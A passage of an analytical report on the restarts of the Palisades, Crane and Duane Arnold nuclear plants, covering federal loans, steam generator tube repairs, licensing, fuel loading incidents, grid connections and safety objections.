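Crane's target date moved from 2028 to 2027 before the loan was made, so the loan did not cause the change. World Nuclear News' *Constellation secures USD1 billion loan for reactor restart* dates the change to June 2025, five months earlier, when the grid operator PJM approved an early connection. Joe Dominguez, Constellation's chief executive, credits both the Department of Energy and FERC with speeding up the project, but there is much better evidence that the grid connection did so than that the loan did.

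An unused loan still has some value because Constellation can draw on it if private borrowing becomes expensive. Constellation (2025) said the loan would lower its financing costs. It is less clear that customers will benefit. Microsoft signed its contract before the loan closed, so Constellation keeps the saving unless the contract adjusts the price.

NextEra could also have raised the money elsewhere. Its adjusted earnings for a single quarter of 2025 were larger than the full loan, and it already had Google's contract. Billingham (2026), in *U.S. Department of Energy loans $1.9B to help restart Duane Arnold*, described the loan as the last piece of financing the plant needed, which may be true of the plan NextEra chose. But even a government that wanted Duane Arnold to reopen could reasonably have waited to see whether NextEra and Google would finance the restart themselves.

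The case for a federal loan is much stronger at Palisades than at Crane, because Holtec had made the Palisades restart depend on federal backing. Taxpayers also have the most to lose at Palisades. Constellation can repay the Crane loan whatever happens to the plant, which makes the loan safe but also means Constellation probably didn't need it.

Critics have concentrated on Palisades. In *Michigan's Budget Boosts Clean Energy in 2023 and Beyond* (2023), the environmental group Sierra Club welcomed most of the clean energy spending in the state's 2023 budget but opposed the money for the plant. Beyond Nuclear, which campaigns against nuclear power, puts public financial support for the restart at $8.3 billion. Its *Breakdown of Bailouts at Holtec's Palisades NPP* gives a total of $15.7 billion when Holtec's plans for small reactors in Michigan are included.

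These totals overstate what the public has given Holtec. They include $7.4 billion in loan guarantees that Holtec had only applied for, to support small reactors. Even if granted, a loan guarantee costs taxpayers its full amount only if the borrower repays nothing. Canary Media reported that the department has separately awarded $400 million for the first of the small reactors, but that money is not for the restart.

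Beyond Nuclear says in *Newly Uncovered Document Reveals Holtec’s Secretive, True Plans for Palisades* that the plant's sales to the cooperatives come to $412.5 million a year, at a price more than 50% above market rates. At a 90% capacity factor, those sales imply a price of about $65 per megawatt-hour, about $22 of it above the market price. The Agriculture Department's awards would cover a little under half of that premium. The cooperatives' members would pay the rest unless market prices rose, which they may well do before 2051.

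Repayment of the federal loan depends on a longer licence. Holtec would have about four years left on the current licence after a restart. Repaying $1.52 billion in that time would take $380 million a year before interest, which would leave almost nothing from the same sales revenue for staff, fuel and maintenance. Over 20 years, repayments would average $76 million a year. The government has in effect lent the money on the assumption that the NRC will renew the licence.

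## How far each restart has got and what delayed it

Palisades is the closest of the three plants to producing power but the furthest behind its original schedule. Crane's target date is now a year earlier than it was. Duane Arnold's target date has not changed, but its restart is more than two years away and much of the rebuilding remains.

| | Earlier target | Present target | Position on 30 November 2026 |
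|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades | October 2025 | No date from the company; its chief executive expects 2026 | Fuel loaded, reactor in cold shutdown |
| Crane | 2028 | 2027 | Environmental review complete, licence changes pending |
| Duane Arnold | First quarter of 2029 | First quarter of 2029, possibly late 2028 | Licence changes pending, cooling towers to rebuild |

### Palisades

Holtec once expected Palisades to supply the grid in October 2025 (E&E News, *Michigan nuclear plant operator delays restart*). In April 2025, it said the work was on schedule and on budget for a fourth-quarter restart (World Nuclear News, *Holtec ready for Palisades to enter operational mode*). In December, it moved the date to early 2026 while crews hurried to finish repairs (Michigan Public, 2025).

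Holtec then gave the end of February as the likely date, and missed that too. By spring it would say only that Palisades would restart "when the plant is ready for long-term operations", according to Nuclear News' *Palisades* (2026). Kevin Kamps of Beyond Nuclear had accused Holtec of "false confidence" about its dates, and his group told ENR that it expected more delays, which then happened.

The steam generators were the biggest known cause of the delay. Plumer (2026), in *U.S. to Lend $1.9 Billion to Restart a Shuttered Nuclear Plant*, attributed the delay to workers finding the generators in worse condition than expected.

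### The steam generator repairs

Palisades is a pressurised water reactor. The water that cools its core is radioactive and under such high pressure that it does not boil. It flows through thousands of narrow metal tubes inside two large vessels, the steam generators, and boils clean water outside the tubes to make steam that drives the turbine. If a tube cracks right through, radioactive water leaks into the steam system and could escape from there to the environment.

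The two generators have been in service since 1992 and contain 16,438 tubes. The plant's owners had plugged 1,159 of them before it closed. Holtec's inspections in 2024 found damage in 949 tubes, about 6% of the total, according to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* of June 2026. One generator had 701 of the damaged tubes and the other had 248. Press reports of thousands of cracked tubes overstate the number.

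The cracks went more than 70% of the way through the wall in several tubes, according to Newsio's *Michigan nuclear plant shows the challenges the U.S. will face* (2025). Holtec's chief executive, Kris Singh, said at the time that no tube had failed. The tubes are made of an alloy that the industry has since found prone to corrosion cracking.

A crew can plug or sleeve a damaged tube. A plug seals the tube, so it no longer carries water or transfers heat. A plant can lose some tubes this way, but each plug leaves less surface for making steam. To sleeve a tube, the crew slides a sleeve of more corrosion-resistant metal inside it, across the crack, and expands the sleeve until it fits tightly against the wall. Water then flows through the sleeve, and the tube stays in use.

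Holtec planned to sleeve about 80% of the damaged tubes and plug the rest, according to Modern Power Systems' *Nuclear plant corrosion exceeds estimates says NRC*. In each generator, it also planned to reopen about 300 tubes that had been plugged since installation. On those figures, Holtec would plug about 190 tubes and reopen about 600 in total, leaving the generators with roughly 400 more working tubes than before the damage appeared.

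The plant's licence allowed Holtec to plug tubes but not to sleeve them, so Holtec needed an amendment. In January 2025, NRC staff warned that gaps in the application could delay their decision and put the restart date at risk (Michigan Public, 2025). Holtec applied in February and received approval on 30 October. The approval date alone ruled out the October target, because Holtec could not run the plant with sleeved tubes until the NRC had allowed them.

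The amendment covers damage where the tubes pass through their support plates. It does not cover tube cracks deep inside the tubesheet, the thick plate near the bottom of each generator to which the tubes are welded. Crews must still plug tubes that have these cracks.

### From approval to fuel loading

The NRC kept to its timetable for the rest of the licensing. It had said it intended to decide by the end of July 2025, and it approved the return to operations on 24 July, 21 months after Holtec began the formal process in October 2023, according to Nuclear News' *Palisades gets a key green light from NRC* (2025). The plant returned to operational status in August, which allowed Holtec to bring in and load fuel, although the reactor was still far from ready to run.

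Another year passed before fuel loading began. Crews refurbished the turbine generator, chemically cleaned the reactor's cooling system and installed a new fuel-handling machine. They also replaced reactor head penetrations, the fittings that let equipment pass through the reactor's lid. When Holtec declared the major projects finished in July 2026, more than 5,000 smaller tasks remained.

In December 2025 the NRC also reported a violation at Palisades over incorrect or missing documents for safety-related equipment, according to Sierra Club's *Issues continue to pile up for Palisades Nuclear Plant restart* (2026). Michigan Public (2026) reported that by February repairs and regulatory requests were accumulating, and critics were also pointing to problems with the plant's welds.

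Workers began loading fuel at Palisades on 30 August 2026. The core holds 204 fuel assemblies (bundles of fuel rods). Some were new and others had been partly used in the plant's last operating cycles, according to Nuclear News' *Fuel loading process begins at Palisades* (2026).

### The tilted fuel assembly

On 21 September Holtec announced that it had stopped loading fuel. An assembly had tipped over after the fuel-handling machine set it down in its place and let go. *Plan OK'd to Move Tilted Nuclear Fuel Assembly* (gHale, 2026) reports that the assembly came to rest at an angle of 30 degrees, with its foot in position and its top leaning against the far side of the core shroud, the structure around the fuel. The NRC confirmed that the fuel rods were intact, according to *MI Nuclear Plant Seeks to Move Tilted Fuel Assembly* (gHale, 2026).

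Ordinary refuelling equipment could not retrieve the assembly. Holtec had a special lifting device designed and built in two weeks, and asked the NRC on 30 September for permission to use it. In mid-October the NRC approved a single use. The crew lifted the assembly into a custom-made canister, secured the lid and moved the canister to the used fuel pool, as World Nuclear News' *Tilted fuel assembly retrieved from Palisades plant* (2026) reported on 26 October.

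The incident delayed fuel loading by about five weeks. World Nuclear News did not report a cause. The fuel-handling machine was new, but that alone does not show that it caused the incident.

### What is left at Palisades

World Nuclear News reported on 30 November that the plant had entered cold shutdown with all 204 assemblies in place. The NRC classes this as Mode 5, on a scale that runs from Mode 6 (refuelling) down to Mode 1 (power operation). Holtec still has to finish testing, bring the coolant to operating conditions and start the reactor before it can connect the generator to the grid. A fault at any step could send the crew back to an earlier one. Singh told the Financial Times that he expected a restart in 2026, ahead of a contract to supply power by March 2027. A restart at the end of December would leave about two months to spare. Holtec took three months to get from the first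 fuel assembly to cold shutdown, so another problem like the tilted assembly could use up most of that margin.

### Crane

Constellation originally planned to restart Crane in 2028 but now aims to generate electricity before the end of 2027 (Acharya, 2026, *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval*).

The grid connection has threatened Crane's schedule more than the reactor's condition has. A plant that closes in PJM's region keeps its interconnection rights for only a limited time. After that, the owner has to apply again, and PJM studies whether the lines can carry the plant's output when demand is highest. If they can't, the plant may have to wait years for network upgrades. In June 2025, PJM approved an early connection for Crane, which let Constellation bring the target forward.

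Constellation also wanted capacity interconnection rights for Crane. A plant without them can sell electricity when the lines have room, but it can't sell capacity. Constellation arranged to take over 760 MW of these rights from a plant in Philadelphia, and FERC approved the transfer in June 2026, World Nuclear News reported. That covers 91% of Crane's 835 MW.

The transfer created no new rights. If the Philadelphia plant was going to close anyway, PJM loses nothing by it. Otherwise, part of Crane's contribution at peak times only replaces what the Philadelphia plant can no longer offer.

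In September 2026 the NRC and the Department of Energy's loan office found that restarting Crane would have no significant environmental impact, World Nuclear News reported. They therefore do not have to prepare a full environmental impact statement, a much longer study. Constellation still needs the exemption and the three licence amendments before it can run the plant.

If everything else is ready by the emergency exercise in February 2027, Constellation will have about ten months to load fuel, test Crane and connect it to the grid by its target date. Palisades took 16 months to get from NRC approval to a fully loaded reactor. Crane should be quicker, because its steam generators passed inspection and Constellation plans to finish most of the restoration before approval, but the schedule leaves little time for delays.

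### Duane Arnold

NextEra's target for restarting Duane Arnold has been the first quarter of 2029, with late 2028 a possibility, since it announced the Google contract in October 2025. The unchanged target is only weak evidence that the project is going well, because Holtec was also reporting that Palisades was on schedule six months before it was due to restart.

The largest known job at Duane Arnold is to replace the cooling towers that the 2020 storm destroyed. The reactor cannot run at full power without them, because a nuclear plant turns only about a third of its heat into electricity and has to get rid of the rest. When the plant generated 615 MW of electricity, the towers released roughly 1,200 MW of waste heat into the air.

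Replacing the towers and the plant's other missing equipment will take a lot of construction, but the work is ordinary and away from the reactor, and NextEra knew about the damage before it set a date. Duane Arnold also cannot have the steam generator tube problem that delayed Palisades, because it is a boiling water reactor, which makes steam in the reactor vessel and has no steam generators.

In August 2025, FERC granted a waiver that let Duane Arnold reclaim its old grid connection without NextEra having to start again as if it were building a new power station. The NRC has issued a draft finding of no significant environmental impact but has not yet issued the exemption or the amendments.

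### Safety objections

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists argues that these old designs do not allow for today's extreme weather. He told the Associated Press that the public money going into restarts should go towards reducing safety risks. The 2020 storm at Duane Arnold supports his point about the weather, but it left the reactor undamaged.

Todd Allen of the University of Michigan compares a restart to getting a car back on the road after several years in a garage. The driver needs a valid licence, and all the parts have to work. He says there is a lot to keep track of but the process is relatively straightforward. This does not really answer Lyman, who thinks the required standard is too low, because Allen is describing how an owner can bring a plant back up to that standard.

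Five groups, including Beyond Nuclear, asked in June 2025 for a hearing on the sleeves meant to repair Palisades' steam generator tubes. They wanted the NRC to refuse the license amendment allowing the sleeves and make Holtec replace the steam generators. An NRC licensing board denied the request that August, and the NRC's commissioners upheld the decision on 15 June 2026.

The groups' expert, Arnold Gundersen, blamed much of the damage on how the generators were stored. He said they went about two years after the plant closed without "wet layup", which protects idle equipment from corrosion by filling it with treated water. The board said this was irrelevant to whether sleeves would work. If Gundersen is right, though, the owner of a closed plant who plans to restart it could avoid some of these repairs by storing the generators properly.

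He also argued that corrosive chemicals had collected in the gaps around the tubes at the tubesheet, where a sleeve would not stop them. The board answered that the amendment did not change how Holtec must treat tubes damaged there.

Third, Gundersen argued that expanding a sleeve stresses the original tube and makes it more likely to crack. He relied on a magazine summary of research by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body. The board found that the underlying report also described how to relieve the stress by heating the tube. Holtec had already acknowledged the extra stress in its application and calculated that it would stay within limits, and the groups had not identified an error in that analysis.

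The groups also pointed to Watts Bar 2, a Tennessee reactor whose owner obtained permission to use sleeves but replaced the steam generators less than two years later. The owner never installed any sleeves, so the case provides little evidence of how well they work.

The commissioners decided that the groups had failed to raise a specific enough dispute about the sleeves, and that the choice between repair and replacement was a business decision for Holtec. They did not rule that the generators would last. The tube inspections that the plant's licence requires once it is running will be a better test of that.

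**The lawsuit over the exemption.** In November 2025 three environmental groups sued to block the Palisades restart. They challenged the NRC's exemption, arguing that federal law does not allow a plant to operate again once it has entered decommissioning. Nuclear News reported that a federal district court in Michigan dismissed the case in 2026 because only a court of appeals can review such a decision. The district court did not decide whether the exemption was lawful. Opponents of the other two restarts now know not to bring the same claim in a district court.

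**Working conditions at Palisades.** In October 2025 a worker fell into the pool in the reactor cavity. In February 2026 sensors detected raised airborne radiation in a work area on two days. Staff took some but not all of the required precautions and did not alert a radiation protection manager, according to Michigan Public's *Federal inspectors say Palisades failed to follow regulations on radiation exposure* (2026). The NRC recorded two violations.

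In October 2026 the NRC found a "chilled work environment" in the supply chain and quality assurance departments, meaning some employees hesitated to raise safety concerns for fear of retaliation. The NRC's *Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Follow-up Inspection Report* (2026) identified no violations and concluded that the problem would not affect the restart. Most staff felt free to speak up. Still, these departments buy parts and check work, and the NRC had already cited the plant for faulty equipment records.

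In *“Nuclear Amateur Hour” Results in Trifecta of Problems at Controversial Nuclear Plant* (2026), the Nuclear Energy Information Service, an Illinois group that opposes the restart, blames the problems at Palisades on Holtec's inexperience, noting that the company had never run a nuclear plant before. Constellation and NextEra both operate several, which may help them avoid some of Holtec's difficulties, though experienced operators can also find cracked tubes.

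### Which delays any restart would meet

Most of the delay at Palisades came from the physical state of the plant. The NRC had approved the return to operations by July 2025 and the sleeves by the end of October. Holtec then needed ten months before it could load fuel. Faster licensing would have saved a few months at most, unless it had also allowed repairs to start sooner.

All three owners have to go through the licensing process, and Holtec went first. Larson (2026), in *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate*, describes the three projects as following the same federal approach. Constellation and NextEra can copy the combination of exemption and amendments that the NRC accepted at Palisades, so their reviews should be more predictable.

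Grid access is another common problem, particularly for plants that have been closed for a long time. Owners may have to wait for the right to deliver power even if they repair the reactor on time. Crane and Duane Arnold, which closed in 2019 and 2020, both needed FERC's help to secure a connection.

Staffing is harder to separate from a plant's condition. Any restart needs newly trained operators and a large repair workforce, but extra repairs mean that workforce must work long hours for more of the year. At Palisades, the NRC granted a series of exemptions from its limits on working hours after August 2025. Because fatigue builds up, it asked for stronger measures against it each time. It extended the third exemption in June 2026, months after Holtec had expected the plant to be running.

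Delays caused by equipment problems are the hardest to plan for, because an owner may not know about the problems until crews open up the plant. Holtec sold Palisades' future output in 2023, the year before it found the damaged tubes.
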